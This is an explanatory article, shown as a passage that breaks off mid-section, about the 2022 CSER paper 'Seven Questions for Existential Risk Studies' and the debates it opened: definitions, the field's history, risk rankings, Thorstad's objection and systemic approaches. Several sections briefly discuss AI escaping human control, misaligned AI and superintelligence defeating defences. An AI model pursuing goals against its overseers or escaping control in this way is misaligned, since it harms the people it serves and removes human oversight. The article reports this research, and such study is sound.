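# "Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies": the 2022 paper by Sundaram, Maas and Beard

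## The paper, its authors and the field it addresses

*Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* (2022) is a paper by Lalitha Sundaram, Matthijs Maas and SJ Beard, researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. Existential Risk Studies is the field that tries to understand and reduce threats to humanity's survival, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Sundaram, Maas and Beard wrote the paper to get the field to examine itself. They call most of the dangers it studies "extreme technological risk", which roughly means a global catastrophe caused by human technology.

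In plain words, and in the authors' order, the seven questions are:

1. How can researchers choose which risks to put first?
2. How, or why, can anyone rank extreme technological risk above other global problems, and what harm might the field itself do?
3. What different ways are there to study and manage these risks?
4. How can the field pursue a coherent scientific approach?
5. How can or should it try to change what happens in the world?
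6. How diverse is the field, and how can greater diversity help it?
7. How can the field best reflect on these questions, and communicate about them, as it grows?

Sundaram, Maas and Beard state that they have no definitive answers to their seven questions. They aim to explore how and why different people would answer differently, drawing on their own experience as well as published research. The debates they mark as open include pluralism (whether a field should sustain several methods and sets of values at once), epistemic modesty (how far researchers should trust their own judgement) and accountability. The paper is therefore closer to an agenda than to a thesis, though the agenda isn't neutral, since the authors ask how more diversity can help and assume that it would.

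### The authors

Sundaram trained as a biologist. Her doctorate, according to CSER's profile *Lalitha Sundaram*, examined what happens inside host cells when the parasite Toxoplasma gondii infects them. She then helped plan how to take a synthetic-biology arsenic sensor from the laboratory into the field, which meant working through the regulations of many countries. At CSER she has concentrated on the governance of new biotechnologies.

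Maas holds a doctorate in international law. According to CSER's page *Matthijs Maas, Research Associate*, he works on the global governance of AI, in particular the design of international institutions and arms control. He has since become a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI. Beard is a philosopher who works on the ethics of humanity's long-term future and on how to evaluate extreme technological risks. In an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, Beard discussed, among other things, what a probability estimate for a one-off global catastrophe could mean.

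All three were already involved with the questions the paper raises. Maas had co-written a proposal for classifying existential risks, and Beard had co-written a history of the field that takes a side in its disputes.

### Publication and the programme behind it

CSER posted the paper on 21 June 2022. In 2024 Sundaram, Maas and Beard published *From Evaluation to Action*, chapter 8 (pages 185 to 234) of *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, which Catherine Rhodes edited for World Scientific. One part of the chapter is headed "Seven Questions about Managing Extreme Technological Risk". The chapter appears to be the published version of the 2022 paper, but this is an inference from the authors and the heading, since the chapter's catalogue record doesn't mention the earlier text.

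The outline shows two differences. The questions, once "for" a research field, are now "about" the task of managing a class of risk. The chapter also has a part on the history of that task "at CSER and Beyond", which fits a book about one research programme.

The programme, also called Managing Extreme Technological Risk, was CSER's flagship project. Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for it, and Rhodes managed it from 2016 to 2020. CSER said the aim was to produce a first model of a systematic way to identify, manage and mitigate such risks. Its hypothesis was that people from many disciplines, working in one centre with strong links to technologists and policymakers, would find things that others had missed. Researchers produced a wide variety of work, including methods for combining expert judgements, a bibliography of the field that machine learning helps to keep current, and a paper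 on how one might prevent a supervolcanic eruption. *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* covers a similarly wide range, from the lessons of cold fusion for scientific reputation to Beard and Patrick Kaczmarek's social-contract approach to evaluating risk.

In *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, Templeton World Charity Foundation announced that the programme would greatly expand the community of scholars, technologists and policymakers who knew about these risks. Sundaram, Maas and Beard asked how the field should conduct itself as it grew, and their own programme had set out to produce that growth.

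### What the terms mean

Researchers still dispute the basic definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most influential one in 2002: an existential risk is one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, shortened this to a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, and used "existential catastrophe" for the destruction itself. Both definitions include the loss of potential, so they could cover a world where everybody lives but civilisation can never develop any further.

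Global catastrophic risk is a looser idea, and researchers have proposed several numerical thresholds for it. Sundaram and Mani (2025) compare them in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council. Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković suggested 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss. A 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation set the threshold at 10% of the world's population. In 2022 Luke Kemp and colleagues raised it to 25% and also required severe disruption of critical systems such as food, because they wanted a term for events without historical precedent.

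The choice of threshold makes a large difference to which events qualify. COVID-19 killed about 7 million people, or as many as 20 million on the upper estimates. The higher figure passes Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold but falls far short of the other two. Even the highest estimate for the 1918 influenza, 100 million deaths, is 5.4% of humanity and also below the 10% threshold.

Sundaram and Mani treat existential risks as the extreme cases of global catastrophic risk. This works for extinction but fits poorly with Bostrom's definition, because humanity could lose its potential without mass deaths, and a threshold based on deaths would not capture that loss. They avoid the problem by adopting a narrower working definition of existential risk, which covers only extinction and the irreversible collapse of society worldwide.

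"Extreme technological risk" sorts dangers by where they come from. CSER set it apart from natural threats such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and gave as examples nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change, ecological collapse and advanced AI. (With climate and ecosystems on the list, "technological" has to stretch to cover human activity in general.)

Three cases show how the terms differ. The Black Death killed more than 10% of humanity, enough to count as a global catastrophe, but humanity recovered, so it was not an existential one. An asteroid impact that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe not caused by technology. An engineered pandemic is an extreme technological risk whether it would kill a fifth of humanity or all of it.

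### Three waves

The definitions differ partly because the people who wrote them cared about different things. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) describe the field's history up to 2020 as three waves, each with its own definitions, values, classifications and methods. Beard's co-author, Émile Torres, is a prominent critic of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

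Sundaram, Maas and Beard begin with the field's prehistory. People have told stories about the end of the world for millennia, but in nearly all of them humanity survives somewhere, on Earth or in an afterlife. Human extinction became a scientific idea only after Georges Cuvier showed that species die out and Charles Darwin placed humans among the animals. Novelists took up the idea early, as Mary Shelley did in *The Last Man* (1826). After 1945, worried scientists took the lead. Some founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and in the 1980s others modelled nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world.

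**The first wave** starts with Bostrom's 2002 paper. Earlier writers had mostly studied one threat at a time. Bostrom treated all the threats as ways humanity could lose its future. Two commitments made that future enormously valuable. Total utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that adds most to the sum of well-being, including by bringing more happy people into existence. Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to outgrow their biological limits.

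With both in place, the numbers get very large. Bostrom supposed that the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, holds 10^13 stars and that an average star could support 10^10 people, which gives 10^23 people per century. His estimate rises to 10^38 if simulated minds count. Compared with figures like these, even a world war looks small, while permanent stagnation becomes one of the worst things that could happen.

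Researchers in this wave sorted risks by cause and looked for a link to cut in each chain from trigger to disaster. They also used the doomsday argument, which the philosopher John Leslie had defended at length. In this argument, a person alive today counts as a random draw from all humans who will ever live. Suppose 100 billion humans have lived so far. The chance of being among them is one in two if the final total is 200 billion, and one in a thousand if it is 100 trillion. Being this early therefore favours the short future over the long one by 500 to 1, before any other evidence is considered. Beard and Torres note that the field widely accepts anthropic arguments of this sort and that outsiders are generally sceptical. They think the first wave's values also had limited appeal outside the field, because most people do not want to maximise the number of posthumans, and a field that appears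 to want this will struggle to find allies.

**The second wave** came with effective altruism, a movement that grew from 2009 onwards and tries to do the most good with given resources. People no longer had to be transhumanists to take part, but the urge to maximise remained. It led many effective altruists to longtermism. They reasoned that if most people who will ever live are still to come, anyone who wants to help as many people as possible should work on the future. Effective altruists ranked problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability, which favoured AI safety and engineered pandemics over nuclear security and climate change, because many more people were already working on the latter two.

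This wave also had its own definition. In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, meaning the value of all possible futures weighted by their probability. They had in mind cases like a global totalitarian state that oppresses people for a time and then happens to collapse. Bostrom's definition excludes this episode because humanity's potential survives, but theirs counts the state's rise as an existential catastrophe if escape looked unlikely when it took power. Beard and Torres judge, however, that the movement's most significant contribution was resources. Its money and people supported existing institutes and helped to found new ones, including CSER.

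**The third wave** grew out of dissatisfaction with sorting risks by cause. Its researchers, many of whom came from disaster studies, earth science or public policy, study how fragile the world is as well as what might hit it. Maas is one of them, and argued with Hin-Yan Liu and Kristian Lauta that a civilisation with deep enough vulnerabilities could fall to a fairly ordinary shock. The ethics changed too. The lawyer and philosopher Karin Kuhlemann, for instance, holds that extinction is bad because of the harm to the people who would go through it. On that view, a disaster that kills most of humanity is nearly as bad as one that kills everyone, so there is much less reason to separate existential risks strictly from other catastrophes. Many third-wave authors therefore prefer to speak of global catastrophic risk, or simply of extinction and collapse.

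Beard and Torres place themselves in the third wave, and their history reflects this, ending its accounts of the first two waves with limitations and its account of the third with lessons. But they add that many researchers have moved between waves and that no wave replaced the one before. They estimate that longtermist effective altruists still made up a large portion of the field, maybe a significant majority, when they wrote.

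Sundaram and Mani adopt this scheme but divide the waves differently. They put Bostrom's early work in the second wave, together with effective altruism and longtermism, which in effect makes the worried scientists the first. Beard and Torres treat those scientists as prehistory and put Bostrom in the first wave and effective altruism in the second. Both accounts put the systems thinkers in the third wave. The difference matters because it affects whether effective altruism is credited with bringing the field new ideas or mostly new people and money.

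### Why 2022

Beard and Torres describe the field's two dominant schools, longtermism and the systems approach, as in many ways incompatible. Sundaram, Maas and Beard thought the field could no longer put off dealing with this split. *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* argues that the field stood at a crossroads because many of the risks were becoming more urgent just as rising attention gave it a greater chance to shape global action. The field therefore had to decide what it was "as a community, as a science, and as a project pursuing change".

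The claim that attention to extreme risks was growing is well supported. Sundaram and Mani credit the COVID-19 pandemic and the war in Ukraine with bringing these risks into national and international risk forums. In the same year as the paper, the United States passed a Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires national disaster planners to assess such risks. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, count around 10 relevant documents in 2010 and more than 150 in 2023. The claim that the risks were growing is harder to check, because it depends on which risks one counts and how one estimates them.

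As the field gained influence, its mistakes could also do more harm. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who criticise the field's older "techno-utopian" outlook in *Democratising Risk*, ask how researchers can make sure nobody uses the catastrophes they study to justify dangerous actions.

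## Which risks come first, and whether they deserve priority

A field that gains influence has to decide where to use it, and *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* starts with that choice. The field can rank risks by likelihood and severity. Effective altruists also consider how far extra work would reduce a risk (tractability) and how little work others already do on it (neglect), which can produce a very different ranking.

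An asteroid ten kilometres wide, like the one that hit the Earth 66 million years ago, might kill everyone. But as ÓhÉigeartaigh reports in *Extinction of the human species* (2025), astronomers have already tracked 95% of the asteroids wider than one kilometre, and the chance that one hits in the coming century is about 1 in 120,000. Asteroids would be near the top of the list if risks were ranked by severity alone, but they rank much lower when probability and neglect also count, because an impact is unlikely and astronomers have already done most of the searching.

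### Ranking the risks

ÓhÉigeartaigh reviewed what could kill everyone and how likely it is. The main results for each hazard are:

| Hazard | Likelihood or scale |
|---|---|
| All natural hazards together | Chance of extinction below 1 in 870,000 a year |
| Natural pandemic | No credible route to extinction on its own |
| Engineered pathogen | Estimates run from "extremely low" to 1 in 30 this century |
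| Nuclear war | Over 5 billion deaths in one model of a US–Russia war, but direct extinction unlikely |
| Climate change | Direct extinction risk very low on two assessments, though the worst cases are little studied |
| AI that escapes human control | 1 in 10 this century, on Ord's estimate |

The largest risk estimates here have the least data behind them. The upper bound for all natural risks, 1 in 870,000 a year, is roughly 1 in 8,700 a century, and Ord's figure for AI is about 870 times that. The natural bound comes from the long survival record of humans and their closest relatives, while the AI figure is Ord's own judgement. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% (depending on the wording) also gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI causes extinction or something equally bad, but similar guesses from many people are weak evidence compared with a track record.

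ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks risks other than AI still deserve attention. It is unclear whether nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage could cause human extinction, but they could do enough harm to justify prevention anyway. A civilisation that deals with them will also be better prepared for worse threats. Two people could therefore agree on every number in the table and still rank nuclear war differently, because one cares only about extinction and the other counts expected deaths.

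Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, tried to rank only the risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. The list had 24 risks, and experts rated the severity of only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that both make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

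Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The threshold for "catastrophic" was low, at a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of losses. Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold for losses in a global catastrophe is 10 trillion dollars, a hundred times higher. In other studies, forecasters' estimates for disasters with 800 million deaths were between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030.

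The top of the ranking is also close to a tie. On the five-point severity scale, the top five risks all average between 3.44 and 3.49. More interesting is what happens to the chance of catastrophe when the experts assume some effort:

| AI risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic efforts | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% | 10 |
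| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% | about 7 |
| Misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend | about 17% | 9% | 8 |
| Competitive dynamics, meaning races that lead developers to release unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% | 10 |

Competitive dynamics comes last of these five by probability and joint first by expected improvement. Centralisation of power goes the other way.

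Saeri and colleagues warn that the last column might not measure tractability, because large risks have more room to fall and experts may have had in mind work that is already under way. The survey did not cover how tractable each risk is, which measures would work, what they would cost or how many people already work on each risk. A funder who wanted to rank risks by tractability and neglect would have to find those numbers elsewhere. The probabilities may also be too high, since people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues.

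Tractability estimates are also problematic. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp complain that many effective altruists dismiss controlling dangerous technologies as intractable without a compelling analysis. Their counterexample is a 1976 treaty against using the weather as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed further research. If everyone assumes that a ban is hopeless, nobody tries one and the assumption goes untested.

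### Bostrom's case for priority

The second of the seven questions is how or why anyone can put these risks ahead of other global problems, such as poverty and disease. Bostrom's answer depends on how many people could live in the future. Humanity can recover from a war or a famine, but extinction would also prevent all those later lives. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everybody, and argued that the second would be many times worse.

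If future people count as much as present ones, a tiny cut in extinction risk could save more lives on average than any programme against poverty. *Democratising Risk* quotes the most famous version of this argument, which assumes a 1% chance that 10^54 people will live in the future, so that the expected number is 10^52. Cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10^-20, then saves 10^32 lives on average. Bostrom put the gain at a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is only 10^20, but the argument works with either figure.

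But this reasoning works for almost any risk, however far-fetched. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger claims to be a wizard and offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but the prize is so large that expected value favours handing over the wallet. Defenders of priority usually avoid this problem, but create another, by replying that the real risks are nowhere near that improbable. Ord, for example, estimates the overall risk for this century at one in six.

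### Thorstad's objection

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad points out that a high risk shrinks the future Bostrom wants to protect. If humanity faces a 20% chance of extinction every century, it is very unlikely to last long enough to produce 10^54 people.

In his basic model, each century of human existence has value v and carries the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is 4v at a risk of 20% and 999v at 0.1%.

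Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century goes up by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r. So the gain is

(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v.

The starting risk, r, cancels out, so it doesn't affect the gain. With r = 20% and f = 10%, the chance of survival rises from 80% to 82% and survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.02 × 5v = 0.1v. The gain would be the same with a starting risk of 2%.

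A tenth of the value of a whole century is an enormous amount of good, but it isn't astronomical, so small reductions in risk no longer automatically outweigh other ways of doing good. Cutting this century's risk by a trillionth could be worth less than lifting several people out of poverty. The objection is hard to dismiss because Thorstad grants his opponents both expected value reasoning and total utilitarianism.

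He also tries to repair the argument. The gain in the example rises to 0.5v if the value of each century grows linearly with time, and to 4.5v if it grows with the square of time. Cutting the risk by 10% in every future century gives only about 0.56v.

The argument does hold if the risk falls after this century. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils", when they have the power to destroy themselves and have not yet learned to control it. Suppose that the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century after that. Surviving this century is then worth v + 999v = 1,000v, and the same two-point improvement gains 0.02 × 1,000v = 20v, which is 200 times as much as before.

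It also matters how long the danger lasts and how far it falls. Running the same 10% cut through Thorstad's model gives:

| Centuries at 20% risk, including this one | Risk per century afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | – | 0.1v |
| 20 | 0.1% | 0.4v |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.8v |
| 5 | 0.1% | 8.3v |
| 1 | 0.1% | 20v |
| 1 | 0.01% | 200v |

The dispute depends on whether the risk will fall soon. Thorstad thinks the evidence for this is poor. One argument that it will fall comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, in which a growing economy pays for ever more safety research. In the comments on the forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one reader notes that the result depends on two assumptions, that safety research reduces risk exponentially and that it does so fast. Nobody has shown that either is true. But a constant 20% risk for thousands of years is also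 an assumption, and a rather strange one. A participant in another forum discussion, *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, thinks risk is unlikely to stay the same over long eras and would prefer models in which it decays.

Someone who reasons by expected value doesn't have to settle the matter. If the case worth 20v has a 10% chance and the case worth 0.1v has a 90% chance, the expected value is about 2.1v, roughly 20 times the value of the pessimistic case alone. This is probably the best reply to Thorstad, but nearly all of the expected value again comes from an optimistic scenario with a modest probability.

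### Other losses that last

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research group Forethought, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that even if the risk does fall and the future is enormous, people who care about the long term should not work on existential risk alone. They argue against Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, which is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. They say this exclusive focus makes sense if likely futures are either extremely good or nearly worthless, with little in between.

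They give an example where the rule goes wrong. Terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with a bioweapon, and the risk of extinction is 1%. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also make all of the future 5% worse by locking in authoritarian control. Without the government, the expected value of the future is 99% of its full value. With it, the figure is 95%. Maxipok recommends the government anyway. (The 5% is an invented number, of course. If the loss were under 1%, the government would be the better choice.)

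MacAskill and Assadi discuss three reasons why futures might divide so sharply. The first is that any decent society might eventually develop into the best one. They reply that a dictator could learn what is good and not care. The second is that there may be a limit to how good a future can be, which most decent futures would nearly reach. They reply that there seems to be no matching limit to how bad a future can be, which could give human survival a negative expected value. The third is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than the alternatives, which would make every other use nearly worthless by comparison. They are agnostic about this one, but point out that rival groups could divide up the resources of space, in which case the future could have any fraction of the best possible value, depending on how the resources were divided.

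All this assumes that differences between surviving societies can last. MacAskill and Assadi think advanced AI could make them last, because an AI system that enforces a constitution could copy itself indefinitely and check the copies against a stored original. They consider this sort of lock-in at least as likely this century as extinction, though their estimate, like most of the probabilities in this debate, is a judgement call.

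### Counting only people alive now

The case for priority also doesn't have to depend on the far future. About 8 billion people are alive today, so cutting the chance that they all die by one percentage point saves 80 million of them on average. This fits Kuhlemann's view that extinction is bad for those who go through it. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom Cremer and Kemp cite, also doesn't count the absence of future people as part of what makes extinction wrong. Thorstad's objection doesn't apply to this argument because it leaves out later centuries, and a higher risk today makes the argument stronger.

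The drawback, as with Kuhlemann's view, is that extinction loses most of the special status that Parfit gave it. Work on AI or pandemics also has to be compared with vaccines and bed nets on the cost of each life saved. It might well save lives at a lower cost. The Delphi study gives some support for this, since its experts expect serious danger within five years, when most people alive today will still be alive. But the catastrophes they considered include purely financial losses, and nobody can turn the percentages into a number of deaths, let alone a cost per life.

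### Harm from the field itself

The world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example stops one disaster but causes another lasting harm. Cremer and Kemp call this danger response risk, and think the techno-utopian approach is especially prone to it. One real proposal, for example, is to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. If a nuclear war stopped the spraying, the warming it had masked would arrive very quickly.

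Cremer and Kemp make the same complaint about AI. Ord considers AI the largest risk of the century, yet he recommends research on how to build advanced AI safely instead of delaying or stopping its development. They think this keeps humanity on the path that Ord calls dangerous, and they trace his advice to values built into the definition of existential risk. Under Bostrom's definition, a nuclear war that kills everyone is an existential catastrophe, and so is a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress. Anyone who accepts this definition will be reluctant to give up a powerful technology.

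Ord tries to stay neutral by leaving humanity's "potential" undefined. He wants humanity to make itself safe first and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what to do with its future. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can tell whether humanity's potential is safe before deciding what that potential is. Their objection seems right for stagnation and dystopia, but it matters much less for extinction, which they accept most people want to avoid.

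Cremer and Kemp also argue that the people making these judgements are unrepresentative. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes total utilitarianism, and 90% of respondents in a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association were men. This evidence is weaker than it looks because neither survey sampled the general public. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist ideas if asked.

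In the comments on Cremer's forum post about *Democratising Risk*, several critics thought that the paper took on too much at once. One said that it often asserted its case without arguing for it, and that it never gave the argument for differential technological development (building protective technologies before dangerous ones). The same critic asked how democratic decisions would take future generations into account. A commenter later objected that a future without industry could also be one where nearly half of all children die. Others replied that opposing particular technologies is different from opposing progress. Cremer's post also said that senior scholars had tried to prevent publication because they feared offending funders, and several funders responded that they welcomed such criticism.

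The complaint that the field refuses to consider stopping a technology is less accurate now than it was in 2021. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a 2024 call by leading biologists to halt work towards "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise. MacAskill and Assadi list international limits on computing power among the ways to delay advanced AI.

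### Does talk of extinction distract?

Another common criticism is that focusing on extinction means neglecting people who are suffering now. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. A control group saw no headlines. The other participants each saw five news headlines with short introductions, all on the same theme, which was either AI as an existential threat, its present harms or its benefits. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how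 much they would matter, though the questions varied by experiment.

The doom headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, when they should have fallen if people had only a limited amount of worry to divide between the two. The 0.12 increase was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

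One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who read the doom headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed significance after the same correction (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a change of 0.11 in the opposite direction, well within the range of chance. Throughout, participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

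This is good evidence against the simple version of the charge, that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or job losses. We can infer little from it about the effects of years of repeated coverage. The experiments also did not measure government spending or legislators' time, where a trade-off seems more likely. It is also unclear whether extinction talk holds the public's attention long enough to crowd out other issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that it has failed to produce sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises when the message is about jobs and mental health.

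### What would change minds

Records of how budgets and parliamentary time shift after a burst of news coverage about extinction would test the distraction charge much better than another headline experiment. To help rank AI risks, Saeri and colleagues suggest a Delphi study of how well different measures work. A count of the money already going to each risk would show how neglected it is.

Thorstad's opponents need examples of dangers that shrink and stay small once people work on them. Asteroid tracking is a partial example, though it has mostly shown that the danger was small to begin with. Nuclear weapons are harder to count as an example because, although the world's stockpile has fallen from over 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,500, key treaties have lapsed and tensions between nuclear powers have grown. If several decades of serious safety work left the total risk about the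 same, Thorstad would look right.

Cremer and Kemp's claim that the field has built a minority's values into its definitions is the easiest to check. Researchers could ask large, representative groups in many countries, after giving them time to discuss it, whether a peaceful future without new technology would be a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. If most said yes, the claim would be much weaker.

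## How to study the risks, and whether the field needs one method

Anyone who lists nuclear war, pandemics and AI as separate risks assumes that researchers can study them one at a time. The third of the seven questions is about other ways to study and manage these risks. Maas had helped propose one such approach years earlier.

### Hazards and systems

Ord's *The Precipice* is a well-known example of studying one hazard at a time. He goes through asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear weapons, climate change, pandemics and AI, and estimates how likely each is to destroy humanity's potential. This approach gives specialists a clear job and funders numbers they can compare. Ord organises most of his analysis by hazard, but he also discusses "risk factors", such as war between great powers, which make other catastrophes more likely.

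Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, which they first presented in 2016, argue that a hazard is only one part of a risk. They write:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external danger, vulnerability is a weakness that makes society more likely to collapse, and exposure brings the two together. An earthquake is a hazard, badly built houses are a vulnerability, and putting those houses in an earthquake zone is exposure. Nobody has units for vulnerability, so the formula that combines the three can't produce a number, but it shows why an ordinary shock could be enough to cause a collapse when society is vulnerable. A "boring apocalypse" is a slow collapse of this kind, with no spectacular event as its cause.

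Liu and colleagues also sort vulnerabilities by how people come to have them, borrowing partly from law. Having no asteroid defence is an omission. Growing the same few staple crops everywhere is closer to negligence. Keeping missiles ready to launch on a warning that might be false is an intentional vulnerability, because governments accept some danger of accidents in return for deterrence. A leftover category covers weaknesses that come with being human, such as needing food and air. The distinction matters because money can fix an omission, but a government has to be persuaded to give up a weakness it keeps on purpose.

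Other researchers at CSER divided the problem differently. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) describes each scenario by the critical system that breaks, how the damage spreads around the world, and the failure to prevent or contain it. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard, Sundaram and colleagues, 2025) adds two ideas.

The first is amplification, where the world's connections turn a shock into something much larger. In 2021 one container ship blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in trade. Connections also protect people from small shocks, because one region can make up for another's bad harvest. Arnscheidt and colleagues compare this to tying together 100 ladders that lean against a wall, which makes each ladder much less likely to fall but means that if they do fall, they all fall at once.

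The second is latent risk, which people create now but becomes active only later. For example, humanity has already burned most of the easily reached coal and oil. This does little harm to an industrial society, but it could stop the survivors of a collapse from building another one.

These ideas have reached policymakers. According to *What could go wrong?*, a 2023 report for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction looked for hazards that could escalate into global catastrophes when combined with matching vulnerabilities and exposures. But CSER's *Global systemic risk* page still describes AI, biotechnology, climate change and nuclear war as typically studied separately.

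### Nuclear famine, studied both ways

If the United States and Russia fought a war that caused a nuclear winter, soot would rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that could wash it out, so harvests would fail for years. In one model of such a war, more than 5 billion people die, nearly all from hunger and many in countries that no missile hit.

A researcher who starts from the hazard asks how likely a nuclear war is and how to prevent it. The obvious measures are smaller arsenals, better communication between governments and an end to launching on warning. This is a good place to start, because preventing the war would prevent all the deaths it would cause.

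A researcher who starts instead from the food system notices that the world depends on a few kinds of grain and that a few countries and companies dominate production. Modern farming also needs fertiliser and machinery, so it fails when factories and transport fail. When food runs short, governments tend to restrict exports, which usually pushes prices up further. Possible measures therefore include food reserves, agreements to keep trade open and foods that people can produce with little sunlight. Liu and colleagues list the lack of investment in such foods as a vulnerability.

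Suppose the war has a 10% chance of happening and would kill 5 billion people, so the expected toll is 500 million. Halving the chance of war would save 250 million lives on average, and so would feeding half of those who would otherwise die. Doing both would reduce the expected toll to 125 million. Unlike arms control, the food measures would also help after a supervolcanic eruption or an asteroid impact.

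Researchers notice some measures only when they study the weapons and the climate together. Liu and colleagues mention "winter-safe" deterrence, meaning arsenals that could still deter an attack but wouldn't cause a nuclear winter.

The two researchers could also disagree about what happens after the famine. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review found direct extinction unlikely, but Arnscheidt and colleagues suggest that small, isolated groups of survivors might fail to cooperate well enough to last, even with enough genetic diversity. They admit that this is speculative.

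The systemic approach has its own problems. Describing global systems as fragile can make it sound as if nobody in particular is responsible for nuclear weapons, even though nine states have them. Arnscheidt and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A more practical difficulty is that the list of weaknesses in the world economy is almost endless, and without at least rough numbers, a funder can't choose between a grain reserve, a new kind of food and arms control.

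### AI as a hazard and as a risk factor

Researchers who treat AI as a single hazard mostly worry about a superintelligence whose goals conflict with human interests. They study when such a system might arrive, how quickly it could improve itself and how to give it safe goals. Liu and colleagues consider this work necessary, but they think AI could also worsen other risks long before a superintelligence arrives.

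The paper's main example is surveillance. AI could help authorities catch someone engineering a pandemic. It could also help a totalitarian state find its opponents, and it could reveal the hidden nuclear forces that a country relies on for deterrence. The same technology would lower one risk and raise two others, and it is not obvious how a single probability of "AI catastrophe" could represent these effects.

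Later work has filled in more of these connections. Maas, Kayla Lucero-Matteucci and Di Cooke wrote a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk* (2023) on military AI as a contributor to global catastrophic risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces six risks step by step from hazard to harm. These include sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, cyberattacks and geopolitical risk.

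The choice of approach affects what people try to do. People who treat AI as the hazard will want alignment research and limits on the most capable systems. Those who consider how AI could make nuclear war more likely will also want rules about its use in early warning and missile command, even for systems nowhere near superintelligent.

How much resilience helps depends on how powerful the AI is. Liu and colleagues make an exception for hazards so extreme that reducing vulnerability is pointless, such as a physics experiment that makes this part of space uninhabitable. A superintelligence that could defeat any defence would be another such hazard, and only prevention would work against it. But secure computers and competent institutions could do a lot to contain an AI system about as dangerous as a hostile state. So some of the disagreement about method comes from disagreement about how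 powerful AI will be.

### Estimating the chance of something new

The paper's fourth question is how the field can pursue a coherent scientific approach. Scientists normally test a claim by repeating an experiment or collecting more cases. Nobody can do this with human extinction, and the record is very short even for nuclear war.

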